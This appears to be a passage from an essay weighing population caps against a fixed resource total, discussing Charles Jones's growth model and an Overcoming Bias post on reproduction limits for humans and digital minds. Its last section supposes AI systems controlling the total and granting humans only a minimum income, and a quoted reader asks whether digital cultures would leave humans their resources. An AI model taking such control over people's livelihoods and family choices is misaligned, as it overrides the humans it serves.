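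Some opponents add that limits would be harmful. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, the economist Charles Jones models an economy in which people discover the ideas that raise living standards. In his model, if the population keeps shrinking, living standards stagnate while humanity gradually dies out, and a government that delays its response may be unable to prevent this. This is a good reason to worry about falling births but a weak reason to reject every cap, because a cap has no direct effect on a population that is already below it and shrinking.

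*Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, a post on Overcoming Bias, opposes strong limits on reproduction for both humans and digital minds. It argues that cultures drift into harmful habits unless competition removes those that fail, and that limits on reproduction would weaken this competition. It also argues that governments probably couldn't manage cultural change well. But competition favours cultures that spread, which may not be good to live in. One reader asked why the winning digital cultures would let weaker humans keep their resources. Unlimited digital growth could therefore harm the human families that some opponents of a cap want to protect.

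The main reply to all these opponents is that a fixed total of resources already implies a population cap, because it can provide a decent minimum for only a limited number of people. Those who accept the fixed total but reject every limit on births still have to say who would get less than that minimum once the population exceeded that number.

The reply is correct, but an implied cap leaves people freer than an imposed one. Under an implied cap, nobody needs permission to have a child while the reserve can support more people. If better technology let each person live on a tenth of the energy, the implied cap would rise tenfold, while a legal maximum of 10 billion would stay fixed until someone changed it. If the reserve yielded more than the bare minimum, humans could also choose between a smaller, richer population and a larger, poorer one.

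That freedom depends on the size of the total. If AI systems offered 8.3 billion humans only enough for a minimum income each, the population could not grow without hardship. Would-be parents would be in much the same position as under an imposed cap, even if the AI systems never required birth permits. The size of the total should therefore have to pass the same tests of need, proportionality and free bargaining as a limit on births.
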